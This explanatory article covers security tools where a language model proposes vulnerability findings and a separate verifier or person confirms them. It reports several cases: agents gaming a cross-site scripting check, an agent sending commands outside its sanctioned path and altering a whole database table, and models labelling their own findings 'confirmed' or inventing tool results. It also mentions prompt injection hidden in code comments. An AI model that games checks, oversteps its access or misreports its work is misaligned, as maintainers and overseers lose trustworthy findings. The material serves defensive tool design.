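# Security tools in which AI proposes findings and something else confirms them

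## Why the component that reports a weakness should not also confirm it

A vulnerability, or weakness, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something harmful, such as read private data, run commands on someone else's machine or knock a service offline. A *finding* is a claim that a particular piece of software has a particular weakness, for example that a web shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. People produce findings by reading code, automated scanners produce them by the thousand, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now produce them too. A finding that hasn't been tested yet is a *candidate*, and many candidates turn out to be wrong. Some security tools therefore have a language model propose candidates, then use a test that runs the code, a second model with a different task, or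 a person to decide which ones are real.

### How scanners and language models produce findings

Static scanners, the older kind of automated tool, read a program's source code without running it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes how scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep work. The scanner converts the code into a database of its structure, then uses prewritten rules to search for a path from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input. The scanner has to approximate to cover millions of lines in a reasonable time.

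One of their examples is a short Java program that takes text from a web request and stores it in a lookup table under one key. It stores a fixed, harmless word under another key, then fetches that word and puts it into a system command. No attacker can influence that command, but CodeQL and Semgrep both flag it because they track that outside data went into the table and that something came out, without tracking the keys. A reported finding that is not real, like this one, is a *false positive*.

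A language model takes in the same code as text, including the comments and variable names, and draws on whatever its training data held about protocols and libraries. It can therefore find problems that scanners can't. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI analyzers can spot code that contradicts its comment or departs from a protocol specification. He rates them significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyzer.

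Scanners and language models make different kinds of mistakes, though. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, distinguish a scanner's false positive, which comes from missing context or a rule that is too broad, from a language model's fluent report about a function or data path that does not exist. They attribute the second kind to the way models generate text, continuing with something statistically plausible where a fact is missing. They argue for this cause more than they measure it, and most of the experiments they cite used older models. Whatever the cause, people who do *triage*, the sorting of reports by whether they are real, new and serious, used to take clear writing as a hint of careful work, but a language model writes just as clearly when the weakness does not exist. The volume of such reports has also become a burden for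 *maintainers*, the people responsible for a software project.

A *proof of concept* is better evidence. It is an input or a small program that triggers the claimed weakness when someone runs it. Even with a proof of concept, a real defect may not be a security weakness. *curl on OSS-Scanner* recounts how the curl maintainers sorted 45 reports from one scanner. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

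### Precision, recall and the rarity of real weaknesses

*Precision* is the share of a tool's reported findings that are real. *Recall* is the share of real weaknesses that the tool reports. Precision depends on what counts as real. For those 45 curl reports, it was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all genuine bugs.

Xiong and Zhang measured both for four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java test programs with known answers.

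| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Share of safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 60.3% | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| Semgrep | 56.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| SonarQube | 51.9% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Joern | 54.7% | 8.2% | 7.2% |

Joern raised few false alarms but missed more than nine in ten weaknesses. SonarQube flagged almost every program. Its precision of about 50% is roughly what a tool would get by flagging every program, since 1,415 of the 2,740 programs (51.6%) are vulnerable.

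In ordinary code, weaknesses are far rarer than one in two, and this rarity makes precision low even for a very good test. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with an example from medicine in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference. In the example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it gives the right answer 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

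Put code in place of patients. A scan covers a million places where a weakness could sit, and 100 of them have one. The test catches 99 of the 100. It also raises a false alarm at 1% of the 999,900 sound places, which makes 9,999. The list now has 10,098 entries, and 99 of them are real. Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(real | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

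The main reason to separate confirmation from reporting is that a second test helps greatly only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose both tests are right 99% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, running the second test on the 10,098 entries the first one reported leaves about 98 real weaknesses and about 100 false alarms, which raises precision from 1% to roughly 50%. A third such test would raise it to 99%. But if the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, all 9,999 false alarms pass again and precision stays at about 1%.

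### When the checker repeats the mistake

Different tools often make the same errors. In Xiong and Zhang's experiment, CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all raised the same false alarm on a block of 710 safe programs, and only 14 false alarms came from CodeQL alone. Adding more language models does not reliably fix this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents (language models that can use tools and work through a task in steps) unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

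The extreme case is a model that rechecks its own candidates, and Stenberg's post describes one. Someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, ran it over curl's source code and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the report's methodology note, the model had re-verified every candidate by inspecting the source "in the main session", so the session that ran the search also did the confirming. The curl security team spent some hours on the five and found one real vulnerability, of low severity, one ordinary bug, and three shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The label "confirmed" was therefore wrong for four of the five, although five is a tiny sample and Stenberg otherwise praises the report, which described about twenty bugs with barely any false positives. Another pass over the source probably would not have helped, because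 much of the dispute was about what the project counts as a weakness.

Giving the check to a separate model removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a model acting as judge may be biased by the candidate report, which it reads before ruling. Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted to validate their own findings". He thought this could change, and pointed to the mathematics olympiad gold medals that Google and OpenAI had just won with models that verified their own work.

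There is also good evidence that a model can be a reliable checker. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged whether proofs of concept submitted by AI agents really worked. It credited 455 successes, four of them wrongly, and missed 13 of the 464 genuine ones, for a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. Two rule-based graders made roughly ten times as many errors. The reference answers came from the same human review that corrected the model's verdicts, which may slightly inflate its scores. More importantly, the model was judging other agents' work, and that work consisted of proofs of concept, which can be run, rather than written arguments. The result therefore supports using a model as a verifier, but not letting it confirm its own claims.

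### Proposer, verifier, human confirmer

A tool built on this separation has three roles. The *proposer*, usually a language model, produces candidate findings. The *verifier*, a separate component, tests a candidate and accepts it, rejects it or leaves it undecided. The *human confirmer* reads the remaining candidates and decides what to do about them. *Confirmation* is the recorded decision that a candidate is real. Some tools let the verifier make this decision, while others reserve it for the human confirmer.

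In an invented example, an online bookshop lets visitors choose how to sort their search results. The shop's code puts the visitor's choice, unaltered, into a command written in SQL, a language for working with databases. A language model reads the code and proposes a candidate finding, which identifies the file and line of a possible SQL injection, a flaw that would let a visitor insert their own database commands. The model cannot mark the candidate as confirmed. The verifier, a small conventional program, requires the model to supply two web requests that should make the database pause, one for one second and the other for five. It sends both several times, along with a harmless request, and stores the response times. If the pauses appear every time, the verifier accepts the candidate. If all three requests return equally fast, it rejects the candidate, and if the server is too erratic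 to tell, the candidate stays undecided. The candidate's entry must cite the stored timings under a rule called *evidence binding*, which requires a claim to cite a stored record of an observation. A developer at the bookshop then reads the claim and the timings, checks that ordinary visitors can reach the page, and confirms or rejects the finding.

Dolan-Gavitt's talk describes a timing check of this kind, and XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* gives a real example. An AI agent flagged a suspected SQL injection in Z-Push, an open-source synchronisation server, after unusual behaviour at login. The surrounding system reported it only after the delays proved consistent and repeatable. XBOW, where Dolan-Gavitt works, builds such systems and chose the example itself, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

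Even when a tool assigns proposing and confirming to separate components, the confirming component can start proposing findings of its own. Xiong and Zhang had a model called DeepSeek Chat verify scanner alerts in two ways, once with a single prompt and once as an agent free to explore the files. The agent got 145 cases wrong that the single prompt got right, and in every one it called a safe program vulnerable. Its explanations moved from the alert it was checking to other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or cookies without protective settings.

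### Two older rules

The idea appeared as early as 1975 in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists *separation of privilege* among its design principles. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should, where feasible, require two keys instead of one, as a bank safe-deposit box does. Different programs, organisations or people can then hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

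Clark and Wilson took their rule, *separation of duty*, from commercial bookkeeping. As they described it in 1987, the rule requires a business to divide an operation among different people, so that whoever orders the goods does not also record their arrival and approve the payment. It also bars a person who certifies a procedure from executing it. Later work applied the rule to each item separately, so that a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared.

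For a security tool, separating the two roles item by item is probably the more useful form, since it allows the same model to propose one candidate and check another. As bookkeepers know, though, this separation protects against one party's failure but does little when both fail together. Two people in an office would have to collude to fail together, but two copies of one language model can do so without any contact, because they are likely to have the same blind spots.

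### Two questions for the evidence

A verifier can be judged by how many false candidates it removes and how many real ones it loses. The usual measure of the second is *retention*, the share of real candidates that survive the verifier. Users soon notice the false candidates that get through, since investigating each one wastes their time. But a real weakness that the verifier rejects disappears from the list, so detecting the loss requires a test set with known answers.

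Xiong and Zhang measured how many false alarms an AI check removes and how many real weaknesses it wrongly dismisses. Between them, their four scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark. Xiong and Zhang then had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, check the alerts using SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run tools. That cut the share to 6.3%. On the vulnerable programs, however, the same combination dismissed 314 of 1,411 real weaknesses, keeping 77.7%. The losses varied widely by category, from 1.1% of the SQL injections to 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing, the use of outdated functions for fingerprinting data. In categories like weak hashing, the agent sometimes dismissed an alert because it considered the problem only a matter of best practice. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 6.3% and 77.7% figures may have changed.

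A filter can remove most false positives without losing many real vulnerabilities. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) reports that QASecClaw, which uses a language-model agent to filter Semgrep's warnings, removed 88.6% of the false positives on the same benchmark while reducing recall by 3.1%. The comparison is loose because QASecClaw started from one scanner's alerts rather than the combined alerts of four.

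Precision on a benchmark where half the programs are vulnerable also does not carry over to ordinary code. If a scanner raises 10,000 alerts on a real project and 100 of them are true, a filter with the rates Xiong and Zhang measured would keep about 78 of the true alerts and about 630 of the 9,900 false ones. It would discard about 22 real weaknesses, and about eight in nine of the remaining alerts would still be false.

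## Limiting what the AI component can write and change

A developer could try to stop a language model from confirming its own findings by writing "never mark a finding as confirmed" in the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it starts. The model would usually comply, but nothing guarantees it. The model also reads the code under review as text. Czarniak (2026) warns in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that attackers can hide instructions, such as an order to ignore vulnerabilities, in code comments or third-party libraries. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

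*Authority separation*, in which the program around the model gives it no means of doing what it must not do, is more dependable. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a worked example for programmers, uses both kinds of rule. It prompts the models to treat text from the repository (the store of a project's source code) as evidence and never as instructions, but a model can fail to do this. The models that judge the findings also have no tools, so even if a planted comment misleads them, they can only return text, which the surrounding program then checks.

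### Six devices, from the record to the repository

Take the invented bookshop from the previous section, where a model suspects an SQL injection. The tool keeps one record per finding, with a status. The model can call a single function, which accepts a file, a line and a description and always stores the status "candidate". If the model writes "this vulnerability is confirmed" in the description, the sentence goes into the description and the status stays the same. The verifier and the developer have functions of their own, so each part of the record has exactly one writer:

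| Part of the record | Language model | Verifier | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File, line and claimed weakness | writes | reads | reads |
| Stored response times | reads | writes | reads |
| Accepted, rejected or undecided | reads | writes | reads |
| Confirmed | reads | reads | writes |

These rights do little if the model can reach the records another way. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a security-testing framework in which a language model plans attacks on a declared target. A single piece of conventional code, the *one code-owned path*, writes every finding and test result to the records.

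That path protects the records, but the agent can still run commands outside it. In one run, the agent sent a web request with curl directly from the command line, then corrected this by repeating the request through the path. Twice, a filter the model had written changed every row of a database table in the practice target, although a proof of concept needed to change only one. This did no harm because the target was disposable. Moutesidis then added a sentence to the prompts forbidding such writes, which is the weaker kind of rule.

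The third device is evidence binding, which in Moutesidis's framework covers claims about past observations. Code can check that a quotation occurs in the stored web response. This shows that the citation is genuine, but the conclusion drawn from it may still be wrong. A proposed action has no evidence to cite yet, so the code instead checks whether it is authorised, in scope and within budget.

OpenAI's example ties each candidate to a file, a line, a version of the code and the scanner rule that flagged it. It also stores a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A model called the validator then proposes one of three verdicts for each candidate: confirmed, not actionable or needs review. The surrounding Python code stops the review if the validator omits a candidate, repeats one or adds one that it was not given.

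The same Python code keeps a candidate at "needs review" if any reviewing model records a *proof gap*, even when the validator's judgment differs. OpenAI uses this term for a missing fact that could change the judgment. For example, one candidate came from crAPI, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. The code read a login token without checking its signature, but only after another service had approved the token. That service's source was not among the reviewed files, so nobody could tell whether it checked signatures properly, and the candidate stayed at "needs review".

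Of the ten candidates in the saved run, six were confirmed, two were not actionable and two needed review. The code could overrule a "confirmed" result but could not determine whether it was correct. All six confirmed findings rest on a model's reading of the source, since the example never runs either application. OpenAI asks for separate evaluation and human review before anyone uses the workflow in production.

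The fourth device, from Moutesidis's framework, is a fixed policy that can lower a finding's severity rating or mark the finding as false, but can't raise the rating. This limits the damage from a model that exaggerates severity. Only the verifier can restore a lowered rating, and it must quote the evidence word for word to do so. The policy doesn't correct ratings that are too low, which may be the worse error, because a reader can recognize an exaggerated report after opening it but may never reach an underrated one when working down a list from the top.

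The fifth device, a *fixed output schema*, is a form with set fields and permitted values. The schema in OpenAI's example permits three verdicts, so the program can reject any reply that contains a fourth. A schema makes it easy for code to check the form of the model's output, but output that fits the schema can still be false.

The last safeguard is to withhold write access to the repository. A tool that only reports findings doesn't need it. A tool that also suggests fixes can deliver them as text, or as a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main code. OpenAI's example produces text instructions for Codex, the company's coding agent, and a person reads them before asking Codex to change anything.

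### Tantular Cyber, where the model only explains

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes Tantular Cyber, a tool whose model has even less authority than one that proposes findings. The tool is for organisations that cannot send their source code to outside services, including many Indonesian banks and government bodies. Everything runs on the developer's own machine, so the model must be small enough to run on a laptop and is less reliable than large hosted models. Conventional scanners therefore decide what the tool reports. The model explains a finding only when the user asks, and does so in Indonesian.

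The tool starts a scan by listing the repository's files. It leaves out any that appear to contain secrets and records why. The scanner Semgrep then searches for five kinds of weakness, including SQL injection and passwords written into the code. A second scanner, tantular-callgraph, traces values passed between functions. The tool masks any secrets and extracts the source lines relevant to each finding.

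The model receives its first input at this point. The tool sends it the finding and those lines, with the repository text marked off as data, and stores its answer separately under the label "advisory". The model can't change a finding's facts or its status, which is always "unverified", so a Tantular report is a list of candidates for the reader to confirm. The tool never runs the scanned code or writes to the repository. Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to let it propose fixes, with a check that reruns the scanners on a patched copy.

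The model's answer must also fit a schema with separate fields for confirmed evidence, possible impact, suggested fix and limitations. A word filter then rejects claims the model has no basis for, such as a statement that someone has verified an exploit. Ghifiardi and Rachman tested the filter with 57 rewordings designed to evade it and documented seven gaps. They acknowledge that new phrasing can get through.

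The scanners were tested on 33 synthetic cases with 78 labelled outcomes. Together, the two scanners found 43 real weaknesses, missed 4 and raised 8 false alarms, for a precision of 0.843 and a recall of 0.915. Semgrep alone raised the same 8 false alarms but found only 36 weaknesses, for a recall of 0.766, so the second scanner added seven real findings and no false alarms.

These figures are weak evidence of how the tool performs on ordinary code, because 47 of the 78 outcomes were real weaknesses. Ghifiardi and Rachman use them only as a minimum for checking whether a later version has become worse. When they tested the tool on seven known locations in real projects, it detected three.

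The explanations did worse. Ghifiardi and Rachman had the model explain 40 findings three times each and checked whether every function name, variable name and line number it cited appeared in the material it had received. They call an explanation *grounded* if it passes. The Tantular model's explanations were grounded 57% of the time, against 95% for Qwen3 8B, another small model given the same prompts. Every explanation from both models fitted the schema, so checking the schema caught none of these errors. But the Tantular model's suggested fixes passed in 20 cases where Qwen3 8B's failed, and the reverse happened in only 3.

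Ghifiardi and Rachman could not reproduce the 57% when they audited their own work. They had not kept the individual explanations from that run. The code version listed in the run's records was created after the run started, and they had discarded the marker that would have shown whether that code contained unsaved changes. Ollama, the program that serves the models, also replaced the files of two models partway through the comparison.

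They did have individual results for some other runs. In one, 45 of 80 explanations (56%) were grounded, so the lost figure is at least plausible. With different settings, the same model reached about 77%. The comparison with Qwen3 8B is therefore a reason to test each model before using it, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The surviving results also exposed a weakness in the check. Every failed explanation named at least one piece of code that the model had not seen. A shorter prompt raised the share of explanations scored as grounded from 56% to 72%, but the scoring left out 8 of the 80 explanations because they cited nothing. Counting those as failures lowers the share to 65%. An evidence-binding rule can fail in the same way if it checks a model's citations without requiring the model to give any.

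Because only the scanners determine what goes into the report, a badly trained or sabotaged model can't remove a real weakness from it. This separation doesn't protect developers from errors in the model's explanations. Ghifiardi and Rachman point out that an invented function name can send a developer to the wrong file. An explanation that understates a real weakness could do more harm, since the developer might dismiss the finding. The grounding check wouldn't necessarily catch this, because an explanation that uses only real names can still be wrong about what the code does.

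The design also limits detection, because the model can't add any of the 4 weaknesses the scanners missed or remove any of their 8 false alarms, even if it identifies them. Stenberg's experience with curl suggests that this gives up a lot, at least with a strong model, since he rates AI analyzers well above traditional ones. The restriction is probably justified for a small model that cites code it hasn't seen in perhaps a third of its explanations.

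Ghifiardi and Rachman want to apply the same separation to changes to the model itself. A script or AI system may propose an improvement but cannot access the production system. An independent evaluator holds the test data, and a review board decides whether to release the new version. They have not yet run this process.

### Correct rules that combined badly

Moutesidis's framework has six layers of control. Four are the single write path, evidence binding, the one-way severity rule and a verifier, which is a second model whose verdicts the code enforces. The fifth limits which systems the agent may contact, using both a standing rule and a separate declaration for each run so that one still holds if the other fails. The sixth makes the final report list what the agent did not do, such as targets it skipped, because otherwise a scan that never reached its targets would look the same as one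 that checked them and found no problems.

The verifier, rather than any of the fixed rules, determines whether a vulnerability is real, and it did the filtering in Moutesidis's experiments.

Moutesidis used the framework's decision log to reconstruct five defects in the controls and a sixth in the software that evaluated them. In each case, the individual rules worked as designed, and the error came from how they combined.

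In the clearest case, an agent had proved that an outsider could take over the administrator's account without logging in, and the report quoted the proof. But the proof was in a structured format, and the field that the severity grader read accepted only plain text. The grader therefore received an effectively empty field and rated the evidence as thin. The severity rule then capped the rating, as it should for thin evidence, so a critical vulnerability was reported with a middling rating.

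The author of the finding noticed and submitted it again with the missing proof attached. The framework's duplicate remover compared the type of weakness, the web address and the title. All three matched, so it kept the old version and discarded the new one, which never reached the severity rule. The log recorded "duplicate skipped", as it would for a real duplicate, so anyone reading it would have thought the system was working. Moutesidis has since changed the duplicate remover to let a repeated claim through if it includes new proof.

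Another defect exposed login details. One routine masked them in the summary of a finding, but another attached the complete web request and response to the same record as evidence, where the details were still readable. Masking can also remove too much. In one run, the verifier rejected a genuine account takeover because masking had removed the part of the request that identified the user, and with it the passage the verifier needed to quote.

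Testing each rule separately would have missed these defects. A better test would send a known critical finding through the whole system and check that it comes out rated critical, then send it again with stronger evidence and check that the evidence arrives. The single write path helped with the repairs, because Moutesidis could mask and convert evidence in one place for every record. He does not claim that the repairs have eliminated the problems. The list is one developer's account of his own system, tested on practice applications, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

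### What the commercial tools can change without approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools that find vulnerabilities and suggest fixes. Both promise that a person decides whether to apply a fix, but this promise is narrower than it may seem.

Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) introduced Claude Code Security in February as a limited preview. Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that a person must review and approve every patch made by the product, which is now called Claude Security. Before that review, the tool prepares a patch for each validated finding and creates a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code alone. Anthropic says that nothing ships from the branch without the customer's approval.

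Findings can appear in the customer's list without a person approving them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, each finding first goes through several stages of verification in which Claude challenges its own results. The same product therefore proposes and verifies findings, and people judge them afterwards. A user can then dismiss a finding as a false positive, with a reason. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security*, a dismissed finding will not reappear in future scans. This saves work if the dismissal is correct, but it hides a real weakness if the user dismisses one by mistake, perhaps because the finding was poorly explained.

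Anthropic says that Claude also marks a finding as fixed once the fix ships. An engineer can open a finding in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start the fix and mark the finding as resolved in one session. A separate setting controls how much the agent may do there without asking. The default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor is "auto mode", in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. A person may therefore approve the finished patch without having approved the steps that produced it.

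Similarly, OpenAI's tool doesn't change code automatically, according to the company's *Codex Security*. It proposes a patch, which a user can turn into a pull request. It analyzes a temporary copy of the repository in an isolated environment, where it tries to reproduce each suspected weakness. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, a finding that it fails to reproduce stays in the list as unvalidated, with a log of the attempt. That is a safer default than deleting the finding, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that the code is sound.

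OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* sets out the most detailed rules, which are for the Codex Security workspace. The user asks for a patch for a finding that someone has already accepted. Codex writes the patch to a separate file without changing the working copy of the code. The user reads the patch and chooses whether to apply it, then asks Codex to rerun the original attack and the relevant tests. Even after a successful result, the user decides whether to close the finding.

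| Decision | Claude Security | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a finding | Claude, after checking its own results | Codex, which marks whether it could reproduce the weakness |
| Putting a fix into the main code | a person | a person |
| Closing a finding after a fix | Claude or a person | a person, in the workspace |

OpenAI also offers an automated mode that removes one of these human decisions. A company can run Codex in its build pipeline, the system that tests each code change before release. A single run scans the change and writes a fix for every finding, without anyone accepting the findings first. A person still reviews the result before merging it, but has to judge whether the weakness was real and whether the patch is good at the same time. The finished patch already suggests that the weakness was real.

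All of this comes from the products' makers. A customer who doesn't want to rely on their account can set limits in the repository itself. Czarniak recommends restricting agents in the build pipeline to pull requests and giving them short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under review. An attacker who took over such an agent couldn't use it to change the company's other code. Czarniak also advises keeping a log that nobody can alter, which records the version of the model that proposed each fix, the test results and the name of the engineer who approved the merge.

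## Confirming a finding by running the code

The best grounds for confirming a finding are usually that the weakness shows up when the program runs. Many models can now run commands, so a tool could ask the model to try its own attack and report the result. Dolan-Gavitt gave an example in his talk of how this goes wrong. An agent tried to read the password file of the server it was attacking, but it made a quoting mistake, an error in the punctuation that tells a command line which text to run and which to pass along. The command read the password file on the agent's own machine instead. Nearly every Linux computer keeps such a file in the same place with similar contents, so the output looked right and the agent took it for a successful attack.

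The agent had run something, but nothing showed that the output came from the target. Ding and colleagues describe a related failure that they consider understudied. An agent calls a tool and then misreads or invents the result, so an analysis looks tested when it isn't. A verifier avoids both problems if it runs the proof itself and looks for an effect that only the target could have produced.

### From a claim to a recorded effect

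Suppose a model claims that the invented bookshop's invoice page lets any visitor download any file on the server. The verifier first sets up a fresh copy of the shop in an isolated environment. The copy has to run the shop's own code, without edits by the proposer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, makes this a rule for its proofs. The verifier also has to prevent easy false successes. For example, Dolan-Gavitt advises changing default passwords, because agents otherwise get counted as successful for logging in as the administrator.

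The verifier then writes a random string into a file outside the folder that the website is allowed to serve. The model supplies the web request that supposedly fetches this file, and the verifier sends it. The verifier confirms the finding only if the response contains the random string, which the model could not have learned without fetching the file.

Last, the verifier stores the request, the response, the version of the code and the settings it used. Anyone can then repeat the test, and a developer can run the same request before and after a fix.

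### Matching the effect to the weakness

A random string planted in a file can confirm only weaknesses that expose files. For programs written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, the usual evidence comes from *memory-error detectors*, also called sanitizers. A developer builds the program with extra checks on its memory use, and the program stops with an error report if, for example, it writes past the end of the space reserved for a piece of text. Without the detector, the mistake might go unnoticed. Each detector covers only certain mistakes, so the verifier has to choose the right one.

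*Planted secrets* suit weaknesses that let an outsider read something private. Dolan-Gavitt calls them canaries or flags. The secret goes in a file on the server for attacks that read files or run commands, and in the database for SQL injection. Server-side request forgery lets an outsider make a server fetch addresses that only the server can reach, so the secret for that flaw goes on a second web server inside the target's private network.

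That last arrangement exposed a real flaw in Apache Druid, an open-source database. Druid built an internal web address by joining pieces of text, including one from the visitor. The agent supplied an @ sign followed by the name of the private web server. In a web address, text between the slashes and an @ is treated as a user name, and the server's name comes after the @. Druid therefore contacted the private server and returned the secret.

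Some attacks, such as some injected commands, produce no visible response. A *callback* can reveal them. The proof makes the target contact a server that the tester owns, at an address created for that one test, and the server logs the visit. The verifier should also check where the visit came from, because an agent with internet access could open the address itself.

For weaknesses that let an outsider change data, the verifier can *read back a changed value*. In the bookshop, it could store a random delivery note in one customer's account, run the proof while logged in as a different customer, then log in as the first customer and check whether the note has changed. An "update successful" message from the shop would be weaker evidence, since a badly written page might show it without saving anything.

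### Checks on systems the tester does not control

Planting secrets requires control over the target. A tester has that control over open-source software, which anyone can install, but not over a company's live website. For live sites, Dolan-Gavitt uses checks that don't need the site owner's cooperation.

One example is his check for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The agent supplies a web address, and conventional code opens it in a browser without a visible window, then checks that a pop-up appears with a set message and belongs to the target site. For an open redirect, where a link to a trusted site forwards visitors somewhere else, the code checks that the address starts at the target and ends at a domain XBOW specifies.

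Cache poisoning takes more steps to confirm. A cache keeps copies of pages to serve to later visitors, and an attacker may be able to make it store an error page instead. The check first sends an ordinary request ten times and discards responses that vary on their own. It then changes a part of the request that the cache ignores when looking up a page, in a way that should produce an error. Finally, it sends the ordinary request again. If the error page comes back, the cache has stored it. The check adds a random value to its requests so that real visitors don't receive the error page.

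These checks are easier to cheat than planted secrets, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three times an agent beat the check for cross-site scripting. In the first, the check accepted any kind of address, so the agent submitted one that consisted entirely of a script, and the browser ran it without any flaw in the target. In the second, his team had switched off a browser rule that keeps websites from interfering with one another, and the agent used this to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the check also accepted a message in the browser's log because some firewalls block the usual pop-up command, but the message turned out to be too easy to produce.

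The problem extends beyond browsers and agents. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) found that a tested system can make fixed rules give the wrong result when it writes the evidence they check.

Stricter checks reject more real weaknesses. To confirm that a server exposes its files, Dolan-Gavitt could ask the agent for one request that returns the server's password file. This check is easy to pass, but it lets more false positives through. He could instead ask for a program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The program is much harder to fake, but an agent with a real finding may fail to write it.

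His team applied the planted secrets and the scripting check to software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, attacking each selected program 100 times for each type of weakness. By the time of the talk, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had roughly 650 more waiting. Twenty-two had received public vulnerability numbers. These counts show that automatic checks can work at scale, but not how often they err. The mix of findings may also reflect what the checks handle well, since 46% of the reports concerned a single form of cross-site scripting.

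### Access rules and business logic

Suppose an online bookshop shows order 1001 at an address ending in 1001, and a customer who changes the ending to 1002 sees someone else's order. The program doesn't crash, and the page looks like any other order page. To recognise the weakness, a verifier needs information about who is allowed to see order 1002, because the same page would be fine if the visitor worked in the shop's warehouse.

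A person can supply that knowledge before the test starts. Dolan-Gavitt recommends planting secrets by hand in places an attacker shouldn't be able to see, such as another user's private profile or an administrators-only area. With this method, an agent found a way around the access rules in Redmine, a project management program. The person still has to know which places are off limits.

Business logic, the rules by which a program does its job, is harder still to check. If a customer can apply the same discount code twice, no secret leaks and every value in the database may be valid. The shop may even intend to allow it. A verifier could confirm that the price fell twice, but someone has to specify that it should fall only once. Dolan-Gavitt suggests that future agents might plant the secrets for such tests. That would save labour, but a model would then decide what counts as a violation,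 and taking that decision away from the model was much of the purpose of the separate check.

### A verifier with an "uncertain" verdict

Many test runs produce neither a crash nor a planted secret, and a verifier needs a rule for handling them. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in FALCON, which tests code written by AI coding agents. A model acting as the attacker writes short scripts called *probes*, each of which calls one part of the new code with a hostile input. The attacker isn't allowed to specify what the correct result would be or whether the code is safe. FALCON runs each probe in isolation and records a *trace*, which includes the input, the output, any errors and the sequence of function calls. It then restores the files so that one probe can't affect the next.

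Before judging a trace, FALCON checks that the probe tested what it was supposed to test. A probe might replace the function under attack with its own version, or open a secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON applies nine rules to catch such problems before the probe runs, then applies three more to the trace to check that the target produced the reported effect.

The verifier then applies the following rules in order:

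1. If the target crashed because of a memory error or a sanitizer stopped it, the trace is insecure.
2. Otherwise, if any of 21 detectors matches, the trace is insecure. Each detector looks for the visible consequence of a type of weakness, such as a planted secret in the output or the attacker's text inside a system command.
3. Otherwise, if the trace shows benign behaviour, such as a hostile script that the program has made harmless, it is secure.
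4. Any other trace is uncertain and goes to a model judge, which reads the trace and the task description but never sees the code.

The third rule also clears some traces because they contain little information and nothing suspicious. "Secure" therefore means that FALCON observed no violation. In this version, no trace stays undecided, because the model judge has to choose between secure and insecure even on weak evidence. FALCON labels the whole program insecure if any trace is insecure. If every probe fails the initial check, it returns "no evidence" instead of "secure".

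When Le and colleagues use FALCON to train models, they leave out the judge and penalise only code that a fixed rule marks as insecure. They accept missing some weaknesses because repeated false alarms would teach a model to write overcautious code that works less well.

The FALCON paper measures the verifier's accuracy on CWEval, a public set of 119 programming tasks with security tests. The researchers ran the tests on code from three models and compared FALCON's verdicts with the known answers. They also compared FALCON with CodeQL and with models working without the fixed rules.

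| Method | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 68.3% | 2.2% | 83.1% |
| Crashes and detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| Crashes and detectors, with GPT-5 mini judging uncertain traces | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 judging every trace | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 judging the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |

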